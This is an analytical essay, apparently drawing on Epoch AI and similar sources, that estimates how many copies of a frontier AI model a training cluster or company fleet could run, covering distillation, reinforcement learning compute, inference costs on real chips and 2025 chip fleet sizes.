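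Suppose the developer in the reference run trains the dense 2-trillion-parameter model and then distills it into a student with 200 billion active parameters. Pretraining the student on the same 41 trillion tokens would take about 4.9e25 FLOP, a tenth of the teacher's pretraining compute, and add about nine days on the same chips. Those chips could then run ten times as many copies of the student as of the teacher. Overtraining a dense model to reach the same number of copies with the same training compute would require ten times as much text.

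But the large number is for copies of a weaker model, and outsiders can rarely tell how much weaker. No public case seems to report the sizes of both a frontier teacher and its student along with the computing power used for distillation and the ability lost. Comparing V4-Pro with V4-Flash comes closest to showing how much ability is lost when a model is about four times smaller, but DeepSeek does not present V4-Flash as a student of V4-Pro.

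For V4, DeepSeek uses distillation to combine models. It first trains specialist versions for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trains a single model to imitate all of them. DeepSeek does not describe the merged model as smaller than the specialists. A developer's statement that it used distillation is therefore no reason to raise the estimated number of copies.

Other claims of distillation concern one company learning from another's model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, Epoch AI, 2026) mentions Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese company MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model, to train its own model. Denain and Wu cite no confirmation from MiniMax. They also note that GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude, but they give this little weight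 because a model could pick up the habit from AI-written text on the web.

The 13 million alleged exchanges would contain about 52 billion tokens at 4,000 tokens each, the average length that Epoch AI assumes for ChatGPT messages. That is less than 0.2% of the tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro.

A strong model that is cheap to run was not necessarily distilled from a larger one. Epoch AI quotes Amodei's statement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model." If so, an analyst who divided a larger model's training compute by Sonnet's compute per token would be counting a training run that did not contribute to Sonnet.

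Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) suggests that distillation may reduce a model's ability more than published scores show. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle overall, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, the standard tests that companies use to compare models. There is probably also a size below which a model cannot be good at long, varied tasks, however good its teacher is. For copies doing open-ended research, the gap between student and teacher is therefore likely to be larger than the test scores show.

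### Reinforcement learning

The formulas so far assume that training consists of reading text. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes attempts at tasks, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the computation goes into writing text, which is also what copies do after training.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) gives a way to count it. Writing an attempt takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with 6 for ordinary training on a token. Some methods also run the text through a fixed reference version of the model, which takes another 2. If the developer skips the reference model and trains once on every token the model writes, each token takes 8 FLOP per parameter in total. A training run with D pretraining tokens and T tokens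 of attempts then has this ratio:

ratio = C ÷ (2 × N) = (6 × N × D + 8 × N × T) ÷ (2 × N) = 3 × D + 4 × T

An estimate based only on pretraining data leaves out 4 × T, which is no longer a minor term for some models.

In this simple case, writing accounts for a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute, or more if the developer throws away many attempts. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, tested different ways of dividing a fixed compute budget when training models on mathematics problems. When simple rules scored the answers, the best results came from spending about 72% of the compute on adjusting parameters and nearly all the rest on writing. When a separate model scored them, the best share for adjusting parameters fell to about 44%, partly because the scoring model also used compute. The experiments adjusted only a small set of added parameters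 in models of at most 7 billion parameters, so the shares at a frontier company could be quite different.

Chips also run reinforcement learning less efficiently than pretraining. For their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assume that pretraining reaches 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning 5% to 20%, though their appendix uses a lower range of 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning. If a run divided its FLOP equally between the two, with pretraining at 25% of peak and reinforcement learning at 10%, reinforcement learning would take about 70% of the chip time. An analyst who estimates such a run's FLOP from its length and chip count will therefore get too high a figure if they assume the whole run was as efficient as pretraining.

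#### How much of training it takes up

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that developers have shifted from scaling up pretraining to scaling up reinforcement learning. He takes a chart from xAI's Grok 4 launch to mean that the model used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. He thinks OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that point by October 2025 but had not reached it.

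Ord expects the growth to slow. Reinforcement learning used to be such a small part of training that a developer could multiply it by ten and barely increase the total compute. Once it equals pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as large. He also estimates, from charts OpenAI published for its early reasoning models, that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning improves a model as much as 100 times more compute at the time of use.

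Epoch AI considers the evidence for that figure thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from one axis of its original chart, and Ord's estimate relies on the slopes of a few points. Training methods have probably improved since then. In one study Epoch cites, a newer method gained more than twice as much as a standard one from the same increase in compute, although at a much smaller scale than OpenAI's.

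Research on how best to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning is recent and inconclusive. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models to play chess, first on records of human games and then by reinforcement learning on puzzles. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total compute budget grew. But *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical study of a much simpler system, finds that the best share rises and then falls, and that pretraining always gets the most compute.

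Some companies already report shares well above these. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that the coding company Cursor spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining its base model. This is a second-hand report of Cursor's own claim about a specialized product. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach for the next version, with additional pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning.

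#### What it does to the number of copies

Applying the Chinchilla rule to all the training compute overestimates the model's size when a large share went into reinforcement learning, because the rule covers only pretraining. If half of the reference run's compute went into reinforcement learning, applying the rule to the other half would give a dense model with about 1.4 trillion parameters instead of 2 trillion, and the number of copies would rise from 1.6 million to 2.2 million.

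Using more compute for reinforcement learning could also let the number of copies grow faster than the square root of training compute. If a developer keeps the same pretrained model and uses all the extra compute for reinforcement learning, the model doesn't get any larger. Ten times as much compute then gives ten times as many copies, provided the run length stays the same. This can continue only while reinforcement learning keeps improving the model, and Ord and Epoch AI disagree about whether it will.

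The developer also runs many copies of the model before training ends. Suppose a model has 200 billion active parameters, and half of the reference run's compute goes into reinforcement learning at 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The model would write about 160 trillion tokens during training, an average of 20 million per second over the 90 days. That equals 2 million copies working on practice problems the whole time at 10 tokens per second each.

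### Counting each gain once

The multipliers for overtraining, sparsity and distillation can be multiplied together only if each one describes a further reduction in active parameters, starting from the size the previous one left. In that case, multipliers of, say, 3 for overtraining, 6 for sparsity and 10 for distillation would let a developer run 180 times as many copies.

In the reference run, using four times as many tokens per parameter shrinks the dense model from 2 trillion parameters to 1 trillion, which halves the compute per token. If the developer then replaces this with a sparse model in which only 200 billion parameters are active, the compute per token falls by another factor of five. Together these changes cut the compute per token tenfold, so the pretraining data also has to grow tenfold if the total compute stays the same and all goes into pretraining.

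Mixing a measured value with an assumed multiplier can cause mistakes. V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters already reflect its sparsity and overtraining, so multiplying by 6 again would count them twice. The same applies to an estimate that starts from the 33 trillion training tokens. For a distilled model, only the student's active parameters matter, whether their number is low because the model is small or because it is sparse.

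Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. Distillation contributes to that decline, along with better chips, more efficient software and models that need fewer tokens for the same answer. An analyst who multiplies the number of copies by this trend and then adds a separate gain for distillation therefore counts distillation twice.

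Techniques that seem separate can produce overlapping savings. Villalobos and Atkinson looked at pruning, in which a developer removes the least important parameters from a trained model, retrains it and repeats the process. In image models, this cut the compute per use about tenfold but required about five times more training. Pruning and overtraining both work by reducing the number of parameters, so an overtrained model has less left to prune. Villalobos and Atkinson expect combinations of techniques to cut compute per use by at most a factor of 100 to 1,000, and think that using a third technique usually adds little.

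Some techniques reduce the number of copies. If a developer accepts a weaker model and lets it make many attempts, training takes less compute and each answer takes more. When answers are easy to check, as with computer code or formal proofs, Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that a developer could cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 by using up to a million times more compute per answer. When answers are hard to check, they estimate that using about 28 times more compute per answer would cut training compute by only a factor of ten.

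### The reference run with 200 billion active parameters

OpenAI has not published the number of active parameters in GPT-5, but Epoch AI estimates that it is between 50 billion and 300 billion. An estimate of 200 billion is more realistic than 2 trillion for a model sold to millions of people, and it implies 4e11 FLOP per token.

The reference run's chips deliver 6.4e19 FLOP/s. Dividing by 4e11 FLOP per token gives 160 million tokens per second, ten times the dense result. The chips could run 16 million copies at 10 tokens per second each. With 300 billion active parameters, the number would be about 11 million, and with 50 billion it would be about 64 million.

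These results assume that a run of 5e26 FLOP would produce a model of that size, which is almost certainly wrong if the run is all pretraining. Using all of that compute to pretrain a model with 200 billion active parameters would take about 400 trillion tokens, about 12 times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. GPT-5 is also a poor guide to the size of a model trained with this much compute, since Epoch believes its final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's.

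The number of copies depends on what else the compute is used for. The table shows several possibilities for a 90-day run, assuming reinforcement learning uses 8 FLOP per parameter per token.

| How the developer uses the 5e26 FLOP | Pretraining tokens | Active parameters | Copies at 10 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrains a dense model by the Chinchilla rule | 41 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.6 million |
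| Spends half on reinforcement learning | 40 trillion | 1 trillion | 3.1 million |
| Spends half on reinforcement learning | 100 trillion | 420 billion | 7.7 million |
| Spends 90% on reinforcement learning | 41 trillion | 200 billion | 16 million |
| Pretrains the dense model, then a student with 10% more compute | 41 trillion | 200 billion in the student | 16 million of the student, or 1.6 million of the teacher |
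| Spends everything on pretraining | 420 trillion | 200 billion | 16 million |

Both routes to 16 million copies that need only 41 trillion tokens have weaknesses. One uses 90% of the compute for reinforcement learning, well above the equal split Ord infers for Grok 4. The other, distillation, requires nothing unusual, but the copies may be noticeably worse than the model the company used 5e26 FLOP to create. If the copies have to be as good as the best model from the run, 3 million to 8 million is a more defensible range than 16 million.

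Reaching 160 million tokens per second would also require the chips to generate text as efficiently as they train, with each of the 114,000 H100s producing about 1,400 tokens per second.

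## What one copy costs to run on real chips

A chip usually does useful arithmetic more slowly when generating text than when training a model, because it spends much of its time fetching data from its own memory or exchanging data with other chips. The figure of 16 million copies for a model with 200 billion active parameters does not include this slowdown.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

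A model first reads the prompt (prefill) and then writes the answer (decoding). The chips can process thousands of prompt tokens together in one pass because the whole prompt is available from the start, but writing the answer normally takes one pass per token.

Reading and writing a token take about the same amount of arithmetic, but reading goes much faster. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, estimated from chip specifications that H100s use about 17% of their peak arithmetic when they write with Llama 3 70B, a dense model from Meta, and probably 50% or more when they read. Measurements on real hardware show a larger gap. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports that eight older AMD processors read long prompts at about 10,000 tokens per second but wrote only 1,327 tokens per second for 64 users at once.

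### The memory limit on one chip

To write a token, a chip has to load the model's parameters from its memory into its processor. An H100 has 80 GB of fast memory and can read it at up to 3.3 TB per second. If it runs a dense model with 70 billion parameters stored in one byte each, loading all 70 GB takes about 21 milliseconds. With one user, the chip can therefore write about 47 tokens per second, which uses about 0.3% of its peak arithmetic speed of 2e15 FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers.

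Operators recover much of this loss by batching, which means running many requests through the same pass. The chip loads the parameters once and uses them for every request in the batch. In Erdil's simplest formula, the time for one pass is whichever of these is longer:

loading time = bytes of parameters ÷ memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × N × requests in the batch ÷ peak FLOP/s

The best batch makes the two equal. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is about 300 requests.

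| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 47 | 0.3% |
| 30 | 47 | 1,400 | 10% |
| 300 | 47 | 14,000 | 99% |
| 600 | 24 | 14,300 | 100% |

Adding a request doesn't slow the others down until the chip is handling 300 at once. Real chips don't sustain their peak speeds, and Erdil assumes that an H100 reaches at most 75% of its peak memory bandwidth and 70% of its peak arithmetic speed. The parameters also leave only 10 GB of the chip's memory free, which all the requests must share.

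Sparse models make the problem worse. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but different requests use different experts, so a large batch needs nearly all of them. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) describes this as a severe memory-bandwidth bottleneck. Erdil gives a formula for the share of experts a batch needs, assuming each request picks experts at random:

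share of experts loaded = 1 − (1 − 1 ÷ s)^b

Here b is the number of requests, and s is the total number of experts divided by the number each token uses. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 6 of 384 experts per layer, so s is 64. A batch of 64 requests uses about 63% of the experts, and a batch of 256 uses 98%.

The chips therefore load almost the whole model but do arithmetic with only a small part of it for each request. To keep the arithmetic units busy, V3 needs a batch about 18 times larger than a dense model, or roughly 5,500 requests on the numbers above. Operators manage this by spreading the experts over many chips, so each chip loads only a few and uses them for many requests. The chips then have to send data to each other at every layer, which takes time.

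### The cache that grows with the text

A model would waste a great deal of arithmetic if it reprocessed all the earlier text for every new token. Instead, the chips store intermediate results for each earlier token in what engineers call the KV cache, short for key-value cache. They read this cache every time they write a token. Each request has its own, so batching does not spread the cost. The limit on writing becomes:

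tokens per second per chip ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes of parameters ÷ requests in the batch + bytes of cache per request)

Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters that caches about 360 KB for each token of text. After 100,000 tokens, a copy's cache takes up 36 GB. An H100 can read 3.3 TB from memory per second and must read the whole cache to write each token, so it can write at most about 92 tokens per second, however large the batch. If the arithmetic on the parameters at 16-bit precision were the only limit, it could write about 4,000 tokens per second. At $2 an hour for the chip, reading the cache costs $6.06 per million tokens written.

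This matters for the number of copies because most forecasts assume the copies do long tasks. A copy that has worked on a program for hours may have a history of 100,000 tokens or more, which slows it down. Estimating the number of copies by dividing FLOP by FLOP leaves out this slowdown.

Developers have since found ways to shrink the cache. Erdil puts V3's at about 60 KB per token, a sixth of Mistral's. DeepSeek's V4-Pro merges the cache entries of neighboring tokens, in groups of 4 in some layers and 128 in others. With a million tokens of text, its cache is a tenth the size of the cache in V3.2, an earlier DeepSeek model, and it does 27% as much arithmetic per token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a further large cut in a model that matched V4-Pro in DeepSeek's own tests, which were run before the final stages of training. Long-running copies therefore need considerably less hardware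 than an estimate based on Mistral Large 2 would suggest.

### Fast copies or many copies

A request in a small batch gets its next token sooner, but the chips produce fewer tokens per second in total. In the AMD test, a single user got 89 tokens per second. With 32 users, each got about 33, for a total of 1,042. With 64 users, each got about 21, and the total rose only to 1,327.

The research firm SemiAnalysis runs public tests of this trade-off and converts the results into cost. Its *DeepSeek R1 — B300 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* reports that a million tokens from R1, a reasoning model built on V3, cost $0.44 on H100s at 45 tokens per second per user and $1.16 at 71. Each token therefore costs 2.6 times as much when each copy runs 1.6 times as fast. On a fixed number of H100s, choosing the higher speed would cut the number of copies by more than three quarters and their total output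 by 62%.

The cost per token rises much less steeply with speed on a newer system, a rack in which 72 of Nvidia's later chips share very fast connections. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*, going from 54 to 77 tokens per second on this rack raises the cost per million tokens from $0.082 to $0.091. The two comparisons count tokens differently, so their dollar figures can't be compared directly.

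There is also a limit to how fast a copy can run. Splitting each pass over more chips speeds it up until the added communication takes more time than the split saves. Erdil calculates that H100s can run Llama 3.1 405B at no more than 122 tokens per second, with 48 chips serving a single user. He also finds that a dense model's top speed falls with the square root of its size, so a model four times larger runs about half as fast. The copies in AI 2027, which write 500 words per second, would run mostly on specialized inference chips.

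### How much of the peak real services reach

In its estimates of training compute, AI 2027 assumes that chips reach 40% of their peak FLOP/s. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% for serving, based partly on its own estimates for Llama 3.3 and R1. These percentages refer to different peaks, because an H100 is twice as fast with the 8-bit numbers common in serving as with the 16-bit numbers common in training. Under these assumptions, an H100 delivers 4e14 FLOP/s in training and 1e14 to 6e14 in serving, so serving can be anywhere from four times slower than training to 1.5 times faster.

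#### DeepSeek's own service

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reprints figures that DeepSeek published in February 2025 for 24 hours of serving V3 and R1. Users sent 608 billion tokens, and the models wrote 168 billion, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each request. DeepSeek already had stored results from earlier requests for 342 billion of the tokens sent (56%), so it did not have to process them again.

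DeepSeek's service ran on machines with eight H800s each. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same 8-bit speed but slower links between chips. According to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*, the service used 226.75 machines on average. Each machine read about 73,700 tokens per second or wrote about 14,800. At these rates, the day's tokens would require about 95 machines for reading and 131 for writing, which matches the reported average.

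The reading figure includes tokens that DeepSeek loaded from storage. Excluding them, each machine processed about 32,000 tokens per second. The table shows the rates as shares of the 8-bit peak, based on 74 billion FLOP per token for V3's 37 billion active parameters.

| What the chips were doing | Tokens per second per chip | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, if stored tokens count as work | 9,200 | 34% |
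| Reading, without stored tokens | 4,000 | 15% |
| Writing | 1,850 | 7% |
| Whole service, tokens read and written | 2,800 | 10% |
| Whole service, written tokens only | 1,070 | 4% |

The chips were busier than these percentages suggest, because the calculation leaves out the arithmetic of looking back through the earlier text. Erdil says this arithmetic can limit V3 at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens, and the average cache in DeepSeek's service held about 5,000. The omission does not affect the comparison with the simple formula, which leaves out the same arithmetic.

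Under that formula, an H800 that reached 40% of its 16-bit peak in training could generate about 5,400 tokens per second with V3. DeepSeek's chips generated a fifth of that rate on average, or about half of it if input tokens are also counted.

Demand also varies during the day. DeepSeek's service used 278 machines at its peak and about 82% of that number on average. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a 2026 blog post, assumes that commercial services keep half their capacity in reserve for busy periods. Copies doing a company's own research would not face the same daily swings in demand, so the company could probably keep its chips closer to full load.

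#### V4-Pro, from training tokens to copies

V4-Pro allows a check of the whole calculation because DeepSeek has published its numbers of training tokens and active parameters, and outsiders have measured its speed. Its pretraining compute of about 9.7e24 FLOP could generate 99 trillion tokens. Training it in 90 days on B200s, a newer Nvidia chip with a 16-bit peak of 2.5e15 FLOP/s, would take about 1,250 chips running at 40% of that peak. By the simple formula, those chips could generate 12.7 million tokens per second, enough for about 250,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each.

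Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, measured nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt on B200s at 50 tokens per second per user. Each B200 uses about 2.17 kW, including data center overhead, so one chip produces about 1,100 tokens per second. At 50 tokens per second per copy, the 1,250 chips could run about 27,000 copies, roughly a ninth of the predicted number. A shorter training run would raise both numbers by the same factor, so the ratio would not change.

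The true number of copies could be even lower. Elsewhere in the article, Shan and colleagues assume requests with 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of answer. If the throughput figure includes both, the chips generate only about a ninth of the tokens it counts.

On the other hand, the test ran only about six weeks after V4-Pro's release, and better hardware closes much of the gap. Shan and colleagues put the cost at $0.156 per million tokens written on a rack of GB300s, one generation newer than the rack in the R1 comparison. At that cost, a chip that costs an assumed $3 an hour would have to write about 5,300 tokens per second, roughly half of what the formula predicts.

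### What makes serving cheaper

Storing parameters at lower precision, meaning in fewer bits, gives the chip less data to load, and at 8 bits the chip can also do twice as many operations per second as at 16. In Erdil's calculations for Llama 3 70B, going from 16-bit to 8-bit parameters cuts the cost per million tokens from $0.70 to $0.37 and raises the speed for each user from 83 to 99 tokens per second. At 4 bits, the cost falls to $0.23 and the speed rises to 122 tokens per second.

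V4-Pro stores each of its experts' parameters in 4 bits and most others in 8. DeepSeek says current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than two 8-bit numbers, so for now the smaller format mainly saves memory and the time spent reading from it. Rounding parameters can make a model less accurate, so DeepSeek trained V4 with the rounding in place.

**Speculative decoding.** A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks all of them in a single pass. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, then replaces that token. A correction step makes the output follow the same probabilities as if the large model had written everything itself. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability α, and the small model drafts γ at a time, Erdil's formula for the average progress per pass is:

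tokens per pass = (1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α)

If five tokens are drafted and each has an 80% chance of acceptance, each pass yields about 3.4 tokens. Erdil estimates that this would raise the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second and the cost per token by about 12%.

Speculative decoding mainly makes copies faster. It uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle while the chip waits for memory. A chip running a large batch has little idle capacity, and Shan and colleagues found that V4-Pro's built-in drafting tended to reduce output at large batch sizes. An operator who wants as many slow copies as possible would therefore gain little from speculative decoding. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists a new drafting module in the version DeepSeek released in August 2026.

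**Prompt caching.** An agent sends much the same history to the model at every step, so an operator who stores the KV cache between steps does not have to process that history again. Without caching, DeepSeek's service would have needed about 219 machines for reading instead of 95, and about 54% more machines overall. The 01.me estimate assumes that reading takes almost no compute for a long-running agent. That assumption is reasonable for the history but not for new material, and the chips still have to load the stored cache and read it for each token they write.

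Newer chips can run the same model at a lower cost. SemiAnalysis estimates that, at 45 tokens per second per user, R1 costs $0.44 per million tokens on H100s and $0.10 on B300s. At 54 tokens per second, a GB200 rack costs about one-seventh as much per token as H100s. Better software also lowers the cost, especially for new models. In the first weeks after V4-Pro's release, software improvements alone raised its output on B200s by a factor of about 1.7.

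Chips built only for inference can have much more memory bandwidth. Erdil gives the example of Groq, whose chips read memory at up to 80 TB per second, about 24 times as fast as an H100. Yet the fastest services on Groq were only two to three times faster for each user than the fastest on Nvidia chips, because communication between chips also limits speed. Each Groq chip has only about 230 MB of memory, so a large model needs thousands of them.

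### What falling token prices show

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Much of that decline comes from customers switching to smaller models that have caught up with older, larger ones, so a copy of the best new model does not necessarily get cheaper at that rate. A company that still has to run its copies on the H100s it trained on also does not get the savings from new chips. The estimate therefore does not imply that the same cluster could run 5 to 10 times as many copies each year.

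Prices also include profit. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* puts the cost of running DeepSeek's service in February 2025 at $87,072 a day, assuming $2 an hour per chip. That is about $0.52 per million tokens written, including the cost of reading the input. If DeepSeek had charged R1's prices for every token, it would have taken in $562,027 a day, about 6.5 times the cost. It could have cut those prices by more than 80% and still covered the cost of the chips, without changing how they ran.

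Prices are harder to compare between companies. The 01.me post lists output prices of $0.42 per million tokens for DeepSeek's V3.2 and $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, so outsiders can't tell how much of this sixtyfold gap comes from a larger model and how much from a higher margin.

A price is still useful as a rough upper limit on cost, since few companies will sell tokens below cost for long. A company that charges $25 per million tokens probably spends less than that to produce them. Tests of a known model on known chips are much better evidence than prices for estimating the number of copies.

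### The reference run on 160,000 H100s

The estimate of 114,000 H100s for the reference run assumes that the chips reached about 56% of their peak in training. At the 40% given in AI 2027, the run needs about 160,000 H100s, and the rest of the example uses that number. Denain and Wu give a range of 15% to 35% for pretraining. At 25%, the run would need 256,000 chips, which could then run 1.6 times as many copies as 160,000 chips could.

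At 8-bit precision, 160,000 H100s have a combined peak of 3.2e20 FLOP/s. A model with 200 billion active parameters needs 4e11 FLOP per token. The table gives the output at Epoch's low and high utilization and at the rates DeepSeek achieved in its own service. The last column shows each copy's share of the cluster's 12.8 million GB of fast memory.

| Basis | Share of 8-bit peak | Tokens per second | Copies at 10 tokens per second | Memory per copy |
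|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's service, written tokens only | 4% | 32 million | 3.2 million | 4 GB |
| Epoch's low end | 5% | 40 million | 4 million | 3.2 GB |
| DeepSeek's service, tokens read and written | 10% | 82 million | 8.2 million | 1.6 GB |
| Epoch's high end | 30% | 240 million | 24 million | 0.5 GB |

The earlier figure of 16 million copies corresponds to 20% of the peak, twice what DeepSeek's service reached. A range of about 3 million to 8 million is better supported, and the lower end fits copies that also read a lot of new text. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI in 2025 imply that each H100-equivalent used for serving wrote about 480 tokens per second, if GPT-5 wrote 20 trillion tokens a day. That is close to the 510 or so per chip implied by the 10% row, though Epoch had to guess the average length of a message.

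Memory makes the top row of Epoch's range hard to reach with slow copies. At 10 tokens per second, the chip could read its entire memory four times between one of a copy's tokens and the next, so it runs out of space before bandwidth. V3's cache takes 60 KB per token, so 0.5 GB per copy holds about 9,000 tokens of history, with no room set aside for the parameters. At 8.2 million copies, each could hold about 26,000 tokens, and at 3.2 million about 67,000. A model with a smaller cache, like V4-Pro's, would allow much longer histories.

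Running fewer copies at higher speed eases the shortage of space, but on H100s it lowers total output. If total output stayed the same, 3.2 million copies at 10 tokens per second would become 320,000 at 100. The real number would be lower, because costs rose steeply with speed in SemiAnalysis's tests of R1.

All of these figures assume a model with 200 billion active parameters. If it had 420 billion or 1 trillion, as in the runs that are half reinforcement learning, 10% utilization would allow about 3.9 million or 1.6 million copies, respectively, at 10 tokens per second.

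## How much computing power to count

The range of 3 million to 8 million copies covers only the 160,000 H100s that would have trained the reference model. A company able to train such a model has many other chips and can load the same weights onto any of them. An analyst can count four different pools of chips, each suited to a different question.

Counting the cluster used for the final training run gives the number of copies that could run on the chips that trained the model. Davidson, Karnofsky and Amodei all counted this way. The main advantage of this method is that outsiders can work out the cluster's size from the training compute and the length of the run.

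Counting only the chips that already serve customers gives the number of copies the company could run without interrupting its research. But those chips are running an older model, so switching them to the new one would improve the copies customers use without adding many more.

The company could run the most copies by using its whole fleet for them and stopping everything else. If it wanted the copies to do AI research, it would keep many chips for experiments. In the AI 2027 forecast, the leading company in late 2027 uses about 6% of its compute to run automated researchers and 35% for their experiments. The forecast puts that company's total at 15 million to 20 million H100-equivalents, so the 6% is about a million, still six times the size of the reference run's cluster.

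The combined computing power of the world's AI chips, whoever owns them, limits how much AI labor can exist, so it is the amount to count for questions about the whole economy.

The table shows the four pools of computing power at the end of 2025, with OpenAI as the company. The calculations assume a model with 200 billion active parameters and chips that run at 10% of their peak 8-bit speed.

| Pool of chips | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the training cluster | Copies at 10 tokens per second |
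|---|---|---|---|
| The reference run's cluster | 160,000 | 1 | 8.2 million |
| OpenAI's chips for serving customers | about 870,000 | 5.4 | 45 million |
| OpenAI's whole fleet | about 1.74 million | 11 | 89 million |
| The world's working AI chips | 12 to 16 million | 75 to 100 | 615 to 820 million |

The training cluster is about 9% of OpenAI's estimated fleet, so counting the whole fleet multiplies the number of copies by about eleven, with the same model and chips. Raising utilization from 4% to 30% of peak, the widest range for real services, multiplies it by less than eight.

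### How large the fleets are

The figure for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers five developers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Multiple of the reference run's cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7 |
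| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4 |

The reference run takes its size from Grok 4, which SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) trained. SpaceXAI is therefore the company most like the one in the example. A cluster of 160,000 H100s would be about a quarter of its fleet, so the choice of which pool of computing power to count matters much less for SpaceXAI than for OpenAI.

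Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that these are estimates of the chips each developer uses, not the chips it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs share their parent companies' chips with other businesses, and outsiders don't know exactly how Google and Meta divide them.

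Epoch converts a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak speed for 8-bit numbers by the H100's. The unit doesn't account for memory, so two fleets with the same total could run different numbers of copies.

The OpenAI estimate starts from the company's statement that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A newer GB200 chip needs about 2,090 watts but does 2.5 times as much arithmetic. The 1.9 gigawatts could therefore power 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 2.3 million H100s. Epoch assumes the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, which gives the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s.

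A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method gives 384,000.

The remaining doubts are mostly about what the totals include. OpenAI's power figure may cover whole buildings, including cooling, in which case OpenAI had only a little over a million H100-equivalents. But the total probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could increase it by up to about 25%. OpenAI can't move those chips to other work, so they should count toward all the copies of its models but not toward the copies it controls.

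The Anthropic estimate is weaker because it relies on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch suggests two possible reasons for the gap: Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or it may have paid less for its chips, many of which are Amazon's.

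Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Cloud companies need time to install them, so about 16 million were working if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million, and Epoch thinks they probably used less than half of the working total. The rest ran things like smaller companies' language models, image and video generators, and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

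All these figures are for December 2025. Epoch expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power to grow about fourfold in 2026 and the world's about threefold. At those rates, OpenAI would end the year with about 7 million H100-equivalents, and the world would have bought about 60 million. AI 2027, written in April 2025, forecast 18 million for the world at the end of 2025 and 40 million a year later. If Epoch is right, the world's supply is ahead of that forecast.

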